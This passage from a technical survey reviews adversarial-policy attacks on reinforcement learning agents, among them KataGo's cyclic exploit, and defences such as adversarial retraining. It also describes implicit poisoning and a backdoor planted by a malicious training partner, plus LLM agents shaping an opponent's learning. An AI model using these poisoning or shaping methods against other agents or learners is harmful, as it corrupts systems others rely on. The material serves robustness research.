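Gleave and colleagues reported the best of five runs, while Wu and colleagues reported the average of eight and attributed their lower baseline to the choice of starting conditions. Longer training doesn't seem to explain the difference, because Guo and colleagues trained for about 35 million steps instead of 20 million, and their plain PPO adversary still won only about half its games.

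In this game, extra information has made good results more reliable but has not clearly improved on plain PPO's best result. A fairer comparison would give each method the same total number of games against the victim, including those used to search for a reward or train an imitation, and would report both the average and the best run.

This reservation may not apply to other games. In Sumo Humans, where the adversary has to respond to its opponent to stay upright and win, Bui and colleagues found a much larger gap between adversaries with and without forecasts.

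### Attacking a trading program through the market

In *Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents*, Ataiefard and Hemmati (2023) trained an adversary that could influence its victims only by placing orders in a simulated stock market. The victims were a basic trading program, a program that chose among three algorithms, and a commercial program from an industrial partner. The researchers tested each victim in three versions of the market.

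The adversary saw the ten best offers to buy and to sell, some common price indicators, and the victim's decision at each step. It trained with A2C. Its reward depended partly on its own assets and partly on how far its orders shifted the probability that the victim assigned to its chosen action.

Ataiefard and Hemmati call this a gray-box attack because the attacker doesn't know the victim's code or weights, but many trading platforms publish traders' decisions. The adversary's reward also requires the probabilities behind those decisions, which the platforms don't publish. To train this adversary, an attacker would need access to the victim's output probabilities, a copy of the victim, or a good imitation of it.

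The victims' average reward fell from 0.623 to −0.711, and they lost between 64% and 95% of their usual returns. Only 10% to 18% of their losses came from trading directly with the adversary, so most of the damage came through changes in the wider market. The commercial program was the hardest to influence, but small shifts could still be harmful. In one market, the adversary changed the program's output by only 16% on average, yet the program's average reward fell from 0.919 to −1.094.

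These results don't show how much the adversary gained from knowing the probabilities, because the study did not compare this attack with any other. A random trader with the same budget would have been a useful comparison. Orders also change real prices, so a victim could lose money even if it responded sensibly.

The attack cost the adversary 14% to 43% of its budget. The paper argues that the victims lost proportionally more, but it measures their losses as a share of their usual returns and the adversary's as a share of its whole budget. For example, the basic program lost an average of 88% of its returns, and the adversary spent 17% of its budget attacking it. If the program normally earned 10% on its capital, it lost 8.8% of that capital, about half the adversary's 17%.

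### Reading the victim's activations

An attacker with the victim's weights can run a copy of its network and see everything it calculates. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) tested how much this helps in a football simulator where each agent controls a team of 11 players. They trained 20 victims for 50 million steps each, then trained four kinds of adversary against every victim for another 50 million steps, all with PPO.

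Every adversary received the positions of the players and the ball, and the control group received nothing else. A second group also received the victim's probabilities for its 19 possible actions and its estimate of the current state's value. A third group received the positions and the activations of the victim network's last hidden layer, and a fourth received all of this information.

The adversary can use the probabilities to predict the victim's next action. The victim's value estimate helps the adversary learn its own, because in a nearly zero-sum game one is roughly the negative of the other. The activations are harder to interpret, but the victim calculates both its action and its value estimate from them.

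All three groups with extra information scored significantly more net points per game than the control group. (The study did not report win rates.) The two groups that saw the activations did best. After 5 million steps, they were doing as well as the control group after 50 million, and they finished with higher scores.

This is the fairest comparison among these studies, since all four kinds of adversary had the same victims, algorithm and number of steps. It shows a clear gain in learning speed and in the result after 50 million steps. However, the victims had no memory beyond the last four images, so an adversary could in principle have worked out everything in their activations from the same images. With enough training, the control group might have caught up.

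The activations may also have helped because they come from a network that spent 50 million steps learning which features of a football match matter. If so, another skilled player's activations might have been nearly as useful. Giving some adversaries a different agent's activations would have tested this.

Casper and colleagues found a large benefit from giving the activations of the victim's network directly to the adversary at every step. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, the victim's real network was no better than an imitation, but they used it only to calculate an extra term in the training objective. This difference may explain why the two results seem to conflict.

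An adversary trained this way also needs the victim's activations during the attack. The attacker must therefore have the victim's weights and know what the victim observes at each moment, which is realistic if the developer has published the model and both sides see the same scene. Otherwise, as Casper and colleagues point out, the method is mainly useful to developers, who can use their access to find weaknesses before an attacker does.

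## Can an adversary steer a victim that is still learning?

An adversary can steer a learning victim by controlling the conditions under which it learns, but only toward some behaviours. The victim drops behaviour that lowers its reward, so the adversary has to make the target behaviour the most rewarding one available. This is different from attacking a frozen victim, which keeps making the same mistakes, so the adversary only has to find them.

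*Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who controls another agent, the victim's peer, while the victim trains. The attacker tries to make the victim learn a target policy while keeping the peer close to its default policy, so that the attack is hard to notice.

Mohammadi and colleagues avoid the instability of two agents adapting to each other by having the adversary commit to one policy, π_α, before the victim starts training. The victim then faces an ordinary MDP, just as an adversary does against a frozen victim. The adversary therefore only needs to predict the policy the victim will end up with, not each step of its learning. It also needs no access to the training process, provided the victim learns something close to a best response. After training, the adversary can return to its default policy,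 and the victim will keep the target policy until somebody retrains it.

### Making inaction the best choice

Mohammadi and colleagues illustrate the attacker's limits with a one-round game. The peer plays a or b, and the victim plays a, plays b or does nothing. The victim earns 1 for matching the peer, 0 for playing the other letter, and r, a number between 0 and 1, for doing nothing. By default the peer always plays a, so the victim learns to play a.

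Suppose the attacker wants the victim to do nothing. Inaction should beat the alternatives by some margin ε, so that a victim that learns imperfectly still chooses it. If the peer plays a with probability p, the victim earns p on average by playing a and 1 − p by playing b. The attack works only if

$$r \ge \max(p,\, 1-p) + \epsilon.$$

The larger of p and 1 − p is at least 0.5, and it equals 0.5 only when the peer tosses a fair coin. So no policy can succeed unless r is at least 0.5 + ε. A predictable peer can't succeed, because the victim would earn 1 by matching it, and 1 is more than r.

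With r = 0.6 and ε = 0.05, the attack works for any p between 0.45 and 0.55. The option closest to the default is playing a 55% of the time and b 45% of the time. With r = 0.4, the attack cannot reach the target because a victim that picks its better letter always earns at least 0.5.

DQN's deterministic policies are no disadvantage to an adversary facing a frozen victim, but here a DQN adversary would always play the same letter and the victim would learn to match it. Leaving DQN's exploration on would add randomness, but at the same rate in every state, whereas PPO can learn a separate probability for each action in each state. A DQN adversary that saw the round number could alternate between a and b. This would look random to a victim without memory, but a victim with memory would soon learn the pattern.

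Some targets don't need randomness. To make the victim play b, the peer only has to play b.

In game theory, a "no-regret" learner does about as well in the long run as if it had always played the best single action in hindsight. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) describes a 2019 proof that, under mild assumptions, a player can steer such a learner and earn nearly the game's Stackelberg value, which is the most the player could earn by choosing actions with fixed probabilities.

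### The smallest departure from the default

Mohammadi and colleagues state the attacker's general problem as an optimisation. Let ρ(π_α, π_ν) be the victim's expected discounted return, scaled by 1 − γ, and let π† be the target policy. The attacker solves

$$\min_{\pi_\alpha}\ \text{Cost}(\pi_\alpha, \pi_{\text{default}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho(\pi_\alpha,\pi^\dagger) \ge \rho(\pi_\alpha,\pi_\nu) + \epsilon$$

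for every deterministic policy π_ν that differs from the target in some state the victim would visit while following the target. What the victim would do in other states doesn't matter. The cost adds up the changes in the peer's action probabilities. In the one-round game, moving 45 percentage points from a to b costs 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.9, and the highest possible cost is 2.

They also proved a lower bound on the cost of any successful attack:

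$$\text{Cost} \ge \frac{1-\gamma}{2}\cdot\frac{g}{R_{\max} + \gamma V_{\max}}$$

Here g is the most the victim would gain by departing from the target policy in a single state while the peer follows its default policy, counting only states that the victim visits whatever the peer does. R_max is the largest absolute reward, and V_max is the largest value of any state under the default and target policies. A target policy that is far from the victim's interests thus requires a more visible attack.

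In the one-round game with r = 0.6, γ is effectively 0 and g is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the lower bound is 0.2. The minimum cost of a successful attack is 0.9. An upper bound of 1.8 holds if the peer affects the victim's rewards but not the transitions. Together, the bounds exclude little of the range from 0 to 2.

The proof of the upper bound is more informative than the bound's value. It mixes the default policy with the policy that gives the target its largest margin, which is the same form of mixture as in the attack budget. In the example, the second policy plays a and b with equal probability. Using it 90% of the time and playing a otherwise produces b 45% of the time, which is exactly the attack that needs the smallest budget.

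### Why it is hard to tell whether a target is possible

Checking a proposed attack can be easy. Mohammadi and colleagues show that if the victim keeps returning to every state, the attacker needs to compare the target policy only with policies that differ from it in a single state. In one test environment, where the victim has nine states and two actions, this means comparing the target with nine policies out of a total of 512 deterministic ones.

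Finding an attack is harder, because the peer's policy affects both what the victim earns in each state and how often it gets there. The return depends on the product of these two quantities, so a change that makes the target more attractive in one state may undo the attack in another. Mohammadi and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether any successful policy exists, even with no limit on how much the attacker can change the peer's policy.

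Their proof turns a famous logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a game. The puzzle consists of true-or-false variables and a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", and asks whether some assignment of values makes at least one part of every clause true. The game works as follows:

1. Chance picks a clause, and the adversary picks one of its three parts.
2. If the adversary picks "x₁", the target policy tells the victim to go on to a state where the adversary sets the value of x₁. The victim could instead take a payment worth as much as receiving 1 in that state.
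3. If the adversary picks "not x₁", the target policy tells the victim to stop and receive nothing. The victim could instead go on to the state where the adversary sets x₁.
4. In that state, the victim receives more than 1 if the adversary sets x₁ to true and less than 0 if it sets x₁ to false.

The victim follows the target after "x₁" only if it expects more than 1 from the last state, and after "not x₁" only if it expects less than 0. These can't both be true, so an adversary that picks "x₁" in one clause can't pick "not x₁" in another. A successful adversary must therefore choose one part of every clause without contradicting itself, which is the same as solving the puzzle. An efficient test for whether an attack exists would solve every 3-SAT puzzle efficiently, and no known algorithm can do that.

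The result concerns the hardest cases. If the peer can't affect the transitions and the victim visits every state under the target policy, the constraints become linear and standard software can solve the problem.

An attacker who can set the victim's rewards to any value doesn't have this difficulty, because it can always raise the target's reward until the target is best. In the one-round game, it would raise r to 1 + ε. A peer can only change how often the victim receives each of the rewards the game already offers.

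Limits on the size of rewards remove that guarantee. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies MDPs whose rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of a set of features. For some targets, the attacker can make the victim comply in nearly every episode while tampering less and less often. For others, the total amount of tampering must grow in proportion to the number of episodes, even against a standard learner with no special defences. The attacker can find out which case applies by solving a convex program, which software can do efficiently. Bounded reward poisoning can therefore be impractical too, but in this setting that is much easier to find out in advance.

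### Training against a model of the victim

Mohammadi and colleagues designed two algorithms. The first, conservative policy search, needs the complete rules of the environment. It calculates how often the victim visits each state, holds those frequencies fixed, and solves the resulting convex problem for a slightly better adversary. It then recalculates the frequencies and repeats. The frequencies stay accurate only for small changes, so in the main experiments no action probability could change by more than 0.01 per round.

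The second algorithm uses neural networks and PPO, so it can learn from play. It trains the adversary together with a model of the victim, π_ν, on the objective

$$\min_{\pi_\alpha}\max_{\pi_\nu}\ L_{\text{default}}(\pi_\alpha) + \lambda\left[\rho(\pi_\alpha,\pi_\nu) - \rho(\pi_\alpha,\pi^\dagger)\right].$$

The first term penalises the adversary for departing from its default policy. The bracket is how much more the victim can earn by pursuing its own interests than by following the target, and λ sets the weight on this difference. If the victim plays a true best response, the bracket can't fall below zero, so this version can make the target as good as the alternatives but doesn't guarantee a margin over them.

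Training starts by letting the victim model practise against the initial adversary. Each round then has three steps:

1. PPO trains the victim model on the victim's own reward while the adversary stays fixed.
2. The adversary plays some games against the victim model and some against the target policy.
3. A PPO-style update changes the adversary so that the target policy earns more and the victim model earns less, while the penalty pulls it back toward its default.

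The victim model trains for five times as many episodes per round as the adversary. A poorly trained model would underestimate what the real victim could gain by abandoning the target, so the adversary would look successful when it was not. The attacker needs to know the victim's reward function to train this model, but does not interact with the real victim until the attack.

### Navigation, inventory and pushing

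The researchers tested conservative policy search in two small environments. In Navigation, the victim moves left or right among nine states. It gains 5 points when its choice matches the peer's and loses 5 when it doesn't, and some states carry a bonus. By default, the peer always chooses left, and the target is for the victim always to choose right. In Inventory, the victim stocks a warehouse that holds up to nine items, and the peer decides how many items customers demand. By default, the peer chooses demand at random, and the target is for the victim to restock to seven items whenever there are fewer.

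The obvious attack is for the peer to always choose right in Navigation, or always demand seven items in Inventory. Conservative policy search found attacks that departed much less from the peer's default policy. Versions of the search that ignored this departure or took large steps did worse, and large steps made the search especially unreliable in Inventory. Attacks had to depart further from the default when the researchers allowed for a less competent victim, because the target policy then needed a larger margin over the alternatives.

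They also reduced the attacker's influence over the peer, which works like lowering the attack budget. The attack cost rose as influence fell, until the search found no solution. The one-round game shows why the limit can be sharp. With r = 0.6 and ε = 0.05, the peer must play b at least 45% of the time. An attacker with 45% influence would have to play b at every opportunity, and one with 40% influence could not force the target at all. An attacker with only partial control over an agent may still do some damage to a frozen victim, but a learning victim may keep preferring its original policy.

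The main test of the PPO method was a pair of games called Push, in which the victim earns more the closer it is to a goal. The target behavior is for the victim to stop short of the goal. By default, the peer goes to the goal and stays there. In the one-dimensional version, the peer can block the victim's way. In the two-dimensional version, the victim can walk around the peer, so this version adds a penalty of 20 points for each step the victim is close to it.

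For each value of λ, five adversaries were trained, and then five new victims were trained against each one. When λ was high enough, the victims' behaviour was closer to the target than it was with random or hand-written adversaries. In the two-dimensional game, victims kept almost the same average distance from the goal as the target policy would. Raising the penalty for closeness reduced the attack's cost and made it more successful, because it gave the peer more influence over the victim's rewards.

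Training the adversary and the victim for the same number of episodes made the attack less successful. Replacing the victim model with an untrained network also weakened the attack in one dimension, but made little difference in two dimensions. In Navigation, the PPO method did no better than simple alternatives. The real victims and the victim model all learned with PPO, so the tests don't show how well the attack would work on a victim that learns differently.

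### How far has later work gone?

Later researchers have attacked learners in larger games, mostly without trying to dictate the victim's whole policy. In *Fox in the Henhouse*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) tried to teach the victim one short response to a signal. Their attacker supplies a ready-made training partner, like one a developer might download from a public library. The partner can influence the victim only through legal moves in the game.

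The partner usually plays to win. Occasionally it signals the victim by doing nothing for four steps. If the victim then makes the moves the attacker wants, such as also doing nothing for four steps, the partner starts losing on purpose. The victim gradually learns that responding this way to the signal helps it win. After training, any opponent that knows the signal can use it to make the victim stand still.

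A peer that reacts to the victim's earlier actions can sometimes achieve what a one-round adversary cannot. In a two-round version of the matching game with r = 0.4, the peer could toss a coin in the first round, then play a if the victim did nothing and toss the coin again otherwise. A victim that does nothing in the first round and then guesses a earns 0.4 + 1 = 1.4, while one that guesses both times earns 1 on average. The peer still has to randomise, but it can now reward inaction in the next round.

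*Fox in the Henhouse* tested the attack on PPO and DQN victims in three Atari games. The partner gave signals at a rate of 3% during training. Some victims had ordinary image networks and others had LSTMs.

| Game and victim's algorithm | Signal works, image network | Signal works, LSTM | LSTM victim's return, no signals | LSTM victim's return, signals 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, PPO | 34% | 48% | 14.1 | 3.7 |
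| Pong, DQN | 31% | 39% | 14.0 | 5.5 |
| Boxing, PPO | 35% | 91% | 82.6 | 13.1 |
| Boxing, DQN | 34% | 87% | 80.5 | 27.4 |
| Surround, PPO | 67% | 83% | 9.0 | 0.7 |
| Surround, DQN | 53% | 84% | 9.3 | 1.3 |

The attack works on both algorithms, and victims with memory are more vulnerable, probably because they can better connect their response to a later reward. The headline success rate of over 90% applies only to Boxing with PPO and an LSTM. The attack can also lower the victim's score when nobody gives the signal. In Pong, a PPO victim with an image network scored 18.9 after clean training but 15.3 after training with the malicious partner.

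An attacker may also interfere with learning without changing the victim's best policy. In *Adversarial Cheap Talk*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) let an adversary add messages to a PPO victim's observations. The messages had no effect on rewards or transitions, so the best policy stayed the same. Lu and colleagues proved that the messages could not influence a victim that stores its policy in a table and starts out treating all messages alike. In a neural network, however, learning about one situation also changes the response to others, and the adversary used this to stop victims from learning their tasks. It could also teach victims associations during training that let it direct a robot arm to a different destination afterwards.

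The adversary learned only from complete training runs. In the pole-balancing task Cartpole, this meant training about 8.4 million victims from scratch, which is feasible in a fast simulator but not with someone else's deployed system.

Opponent shaping means choosing actions for their effect on another agent's learning. Research on it is the most directly relevant to adversaries that adapt while the victim trains. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) used PPO to train two copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, in repeated two-player games. One copy updated after every 20-round episode. The other, the shaper, updated only once every five episodes, so its return reflected how its opponent had changed over those episodes. In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up betraying each other, whereas the shaper steered its opponent into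 a pattern the shaper could exploit.

Proximal Advantage Alignment builds opponent shaping into PPO's advantage estimates. It favours actions that benefit the other agents when the game has been going better than expected for the agent using it, and actions that harm them when the game has been going worse. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes the method as suitable for continuous actions, partial observations and more than two agents.

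Many shaping methods require access to the opponent's weights, rewards or learning rule. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed this requirement during play by training a network to act as the shaper's learning rule, using only the shaper's own experience and payoffs. The learned rule had the best average score in a tournament against established methods, but the games were limited to four repeated games with two actions per player and the simple Coin Game. Like other shapers, it maximises its own return, so an attacker who wants the victim to learn a particular policy would have to give it a different objective.

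## What protects a victim when the attacker can train again?

A defence protects a victim only if a new adversary, trained against the defended version, also does badly. Most defences enable the victim to beat the adversary that exposed its weakness, but this is much easier to show. Few still work when the attacker trains again, and those that do have mostly been tested against a single kind of attacker in fairly simple games.

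### Why the old adversary is a poor test

In the two-step blocking game, the original victim takes each kind of stride half the time, so an adversary that lies down twice wins 64% of games. If the developer trains the victim against this adversary until the victim learns the best reply, taking only short strides, the adversary never wins. But a short stride leaves the victim within reach of a push, so a new adversary would block upright and win 1 − 0.8² = 36% of games.

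| Victim | Old adversary (lies down) wins | Ordinary blocker (stays upright) wins | Best new adversary wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, long stride half the time | 64% | 19% | 64% |
| Retrained, only short strides | 0% | 36% | 36% |
| Equilibrium, long stride one time in five | 29% | 29% | 29% |

Retraining the victim reduced the most that any adversary can win from 64% to 36%. This improvement is much smaller than it appears from the old adversary's results, and retraining also nearly doubled the victim's losses to an ordinary blocker. A developer who tested only with the old adversary would choose the retrained victim, even though the equilibrium victim is safer.

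A proper test therefore needs a new adversary and some ordinary opponents. It must also account for the attacker's effort, because a short or unlucky training run can miss a serious weakness. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) propose measuring robustness by the computing power an attacker needs to train an adversary that wins a given share of games. No defence can make an even score require more computing power than the developer used to train the victim, since an attacker could repeat that training and win half the time.

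### Fine-tuning against one adversary

In 2019, Gleave and colleagues applied this kind of test to the runner in You Shall Not Pass. They used PPO to fine-tune, or continue training, two versions of the runner. One version played only against the adversary, and the other played against either the adversary or the blocker from self-play, chosen at random at the start of each game.

Both versions learned to beat the adversary, whose win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. The version trained only against the adversary lost its ability to get past a normal blocker. Mixed training limited this damage, but the normal blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%.

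The researchers then trained new adversaries against each version. These adversaries won at least as often as the original one had and also beat the original runner. Judged by win rates, fine-tuning did not protect the victim from an attacker who could train again.

The new adversaries, however, won by lying flat on the ground and tripping the runner, whereas the original adversary made the runner fall without touching it. Gleave and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning seems to protect against attacks that confuse the victim, which forces the adversary to interfere physically. If so, the runner's remaining problem is closer to a lack of skill, and more training might teach it to step over an obstacle. The experiment stopped after one round of defence, so it doesn't show whether further rounds would have worked.

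### Training against many opponents

Gleave and colleagues suggested continually adding new agents to a pool of opponents. The victim would train against each fixed opponent for a long time, to avoid settling on behavior that works only against its current opponents.

How well this defence works depends on which opponents are in the pool. When Peng and colleagues tested PATROL, a two-player defence, in StarCraft II, it did much worse once they had retrained the adversaries and changed how many there were. Their own retraining against neutral agents used adversaries with fixed policies, so it did not test the harder case in which the adversaries train again.

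New DQN adversaries beat even victims trained with the population method PSRO in all five of Ding and colleagues' Atari games. A large pool of policies may still lack one that exploits the victim, particularly if every policy in the pool learned by playing the others. Victims trained with Nash-DQN did much better against new adversaries in most of the games.

### Why should the adversary learn faster than the victim?

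A developer can also train the victim together with a single adversary that keeps changing. The aim is a victim whose worst result is as good as possible. If V(π_ν, π_α) is the victim's expected return, this means solving

$$\max_{\pi_\nu}\,\min_{\pi_\alpha}\, V(\pi_\nu, \pi_\alpha).$$

The victim acts as a leader that commits to a policy, and the adversary acts as a follower that responds to it. The inner minimum is the victim's return against the adversary's best response.

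If the victim and the adversary learn at the same speed, they may cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, if the victim favours rock, the adversary learns to play paper. The victim then learns to play scissors, the adversary learns to play rock, and so on. The victim keeps changing its policy but remains easy to exploit.

Liu and colleagues avoid this by letting the adversary finish learning before the victim takes one small step. Suppose the victim plays rock with probability 0.5 and paper and scissors with probability 0.25 each. The adversary's best response is paper, and the victim loses an average of 0.25 points per round. Against paper, scissors earns 1 point and rock loses 1, so the victim shifts a little probability from rock to scissors. If it now plays rock with probability 0.4, paper with 0.25 and scissors with 0.35, the adversary's best response is rock, but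 the victim loses an average of only 0.1 points per round. With small enough steps, the victim ends up playing each option about a third of the time.

Of five methods compared in rock-paper-scissors, only this one brought the victim's exploitability close to zero. It combines small steps for the victim with a best response for the adversary. The other four did not make the victim hard to exploit. In two of them, both players took small steps, and in the other two, both jumped straight to a best response. Each pair included one version in which the players moved simultaneously and one in which they took turns.

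A complete best response after every step is too expensive in a large game. The practical version, two-speed training, updates both players once per round but gives the adversary a much higher learning rate:

$$\pi_\alpha \leftarrow \pi_\alpha - \eta_\alpha \nabla_{\pi_\alpha} V, \qquad \pi_\nu \leftarrow \pi_\nu + \eta_\nu \nabla_{\pi_\nu} V, \qquad \eta_\nu \ll \eta_\alpha.$$

The victim changes so slowly that the adversary stays close to a best response throughout. PPO can carry out both updates.

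### What the convergence theorem assumes

Liu and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions and with enough updates, both versions bring the average exploitability of the policies the victim uses during training within any chosen error, δ, of the lowest possible value. The developer then picks one of those policies at random, because the theorem does not guarantee that the last one is good. The result holds for any attack budget if the victim trains against an attacker with that budget.

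Two-speed training avoids computing a full best response, but its guarantee of speed is much weaker. When the adversary does compute a full best response, the number of updates grows with 1/δ², so halving the error δ takes four times as many updates. The proof for two-speed training uses learning rates proportional to δ⁴ for the adversary and δ⁸ for the victim. The number of updates then grows with 1/δ¹⁰, so halving the error takes about a thousand times as many. These are worst-case figures, and actual training may be much faster.

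The theorem also assumes that each policy is a table with separate probabilities for each state, so it does not cover the neural networks that most attackers target.

A further condition is that the mismatch coefficient must be finite, because the number of updates grows with it. This coefficient is the largest ratio, across all states, of how often play reaches a state to how often a game starts there. It is infinite even in the two-step blocking game, because play often reaches the second step but no game starts there. A developer could fix this by starting some practice games at the second step. Covering every important position this way would be far harder in a simulated sumo match.

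### Poker and robot sumo

Since the theorem does not cover neural networks, the evidence for two-speed training in practice comes from experiments. Liu and colleagues began with Kuhn poker, a game with a three-card deck that is small enough to calculate the victim's exploitability exactly. The victim that trained against full best responses improved fastest and ended up the least exploitable. Two-speed training came close to this result when the gap between the learning rates was large enough, and did better than training at equal speeds. The same pattern appeared with two learning algorithms.

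In RoboSumo, where no exact calculation is possible, the researchers trained victims for 30 million steps, then froze each one and trained a PPO attacker against it for 20 million steps. Fine-tuning had failed to protect victims in this test. The attackers did worse against victims from two-speed training than against those from equal-speed training, self-play or fictitious self-play.

The researchers also varied the attack budget, both in the victim's training and in the final attack. The attacker's score counts a draw as half a win:

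| Budget in the victim's training | Attack budget 0.3 | Attack budget 0.7 | Attack budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

A developer who does not know the attacker's budget should probably train the victim against attackers with full control. Victims trained this way did slightly worse against weak attacks than victims trained against weak attacks, but no attacker scored more than 0.50 against them. Victims trained against a budget of 0.3 were much more vulnerable to attackers with full control.

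In an evenly matched contest, a best response with full control scores at least 0.5. An attacker that scores 0.50 may therefore be facing a victim with no weaknesses, or it may be too weak to exploit the ones that remain. All the attackers used PPO and trained for less time than the victims, so a longer attack or one with an exploration bonus would be a useful check.

The defence does not seem to have reduced the victims' ordinary skill much. At a budget of 0.3, where the default policy still chooses 70% of the attacked robot's actions, every defended victim did better than the undefended one. A match against the default policy alone would have measured any loss of skill more directly.

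### Does superhuman strength protect a victim?

The simulated robots that Gleave and colleagues attacked were clumsier than people, so a much stronger player might not have had such weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* with KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups of stones by surrounding them.

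KataGo learns by AlphaZero's method. A neural network suggests moves and estimates each player's chance of winning. Before each move, the program uses the network to search through possible continuations, which usually finds a better move than the network's first suggestion. Training then adjusts the network to suggest the moves the search selected and to predict the winner more accurately. PPO and DQN learn only from rewards, without a search to imitate.

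The adversary trained in a similar way, with two main changes. First, it played only against a frozen KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Second, its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This required more than black-box access, but not the weights. The attacker had to run the network on positions of its choice, which anyone with a copy of the program can do.

An untrained adversary would lose every game to a superhuman opponent. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained it against early, weaker versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as it improved, and then gradually let KataGo search more. The adversary could learn even from lost games, because its network was also trained to predict details such as which player would control each point on the board.

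The first successful adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's network playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early and then passed as well, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules. The researchers then added a fixed rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against this version.

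When the researchers repeated the attack against this protected version, they found a much more serious weakness. The new adversary lured KataGo into forming a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounded and captured the group. KataGo often put its own chance of winning above 99% until just before the capture. This "cyclic" attack also worked without the passing rule and against extensive search. The search budget is the number of visits, which is roughly how many positions KataGo examines before a move:

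| KataGo's visits per move | Cyclic adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

Search helps, but not enough to be a practical defence. KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 visits, and ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The win rates for the two largest search budgets are approximate because each comes from only 50 games.

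The adversary beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, who themselves lose to KataGo. It therefore wins by exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo rather than by playing better Go overall. The blocker was similar, since it beat the normal runner but lost to the masked one.

Humans can exploit the same weakness. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games on a public server, without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the attack against several other Go programs. An attacker may therefore be able to learn a strategy on an open program and use it on a closed one, without training against the target. The trained adversary transferred less well, winning 6.1%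 of games against the program Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

### How KataGo's defences fared

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of self-play games (0.08% at first, later a few tenths of a percent) from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version that used only 32 visits per move. But Wang and colleagues then continued training the adversary against the newer networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

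Tseng and colleagues tested later KataGo networks and two other defences in the same way. In their results, the cost of an adversary includes any earlier adversary from which its training started:

| Victim | New adversary | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins at 65,536 visits | Adversary's cost as a share of victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | – | 97% | – | 10% |
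| May 2023, practice positions | Cyclic | – | 47% | – | 13% |
| December 2023, practice positions | "Gift" | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| December 2023, practice positions | Cyclic | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024, more practice positions | Cyclic | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the ninth round | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, trained separately | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
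| Vision transformer | Cyclic | – | – | 78% | 467% |

The practice positions worked well against known adversaries. In February 2024, Wu added positions from the two adversaries that had beaten the December 2023 network. By May, the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the "gift" adversary won none of its 200 games at 512 visits. But a new cyclic adversary then won 75% of games at 4,096 visits. Because it started from an existing adversary, it needed only 293 days of further training on a single V100 graphics processor, about 0.7% of the compute used to train the victim.

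The "gift" adversary exploited a different weakness. It set up positions in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, as if it could capture one in return. The rules forbid that capture because it would repeat an earlier position, so KataGo lost far more than the two stones. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network received an input that marked the forbidden moves. The attack was much less effective when KataGo searched more.

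### Nine rounds of attack and defence

People have to collect practice positions. Tseng and colleagues tried to automate the process by alternating between training a victim and training an adversary. In each round, the victim played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill. The adversary then trained against the improved victim.

Each victim soon won more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the adversary it had trained against, and it also beat the earlier adversaries. But the ninth adversary still won 42% of games against the final victim at 65,536 visits. A separately trained adversary, which had never played the earlier victims, won 81% at 512 visits after training with about 5% of the compute used to train the victim.

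The defence provided some protection. The separate adversary won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, and its progress had stalled. An attacker with a small budget could therefore beat a fast, shallow version of this victim but not one that searched deeply. But the defence weakened the victim's play. The original KataGo network, which had no defence, beat the final victim in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits.

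The experiment also shows that a failed attack does not prove a victim is safe. The adversaries in rounds five, six and eight did badly against their victims, but the ninth adversary beat all of those victims, even when they searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training.

Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the victim to resist them, which limited the number of rounds. All nine adversaries used some form of the cyclic attack, and the victim might have learned more from more varied attacks.

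### Is the network's design to blame?

KataGo and the other vulnerable programs whose designs are public used convolutional networks, which build a picture of the board from small neighbouring areas. Wu suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule might fail for large rings. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly.

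The transformer-based program reached the level of top human players when it used 32,768 visits per move. A cyclic adversary still won 78% of games against it at twice as many visits. Even the original adversary, which had never played against a transformer in training, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. The convolutional design is therefore not the only cause of the vulnerability, although a much deeper transformer might do better.

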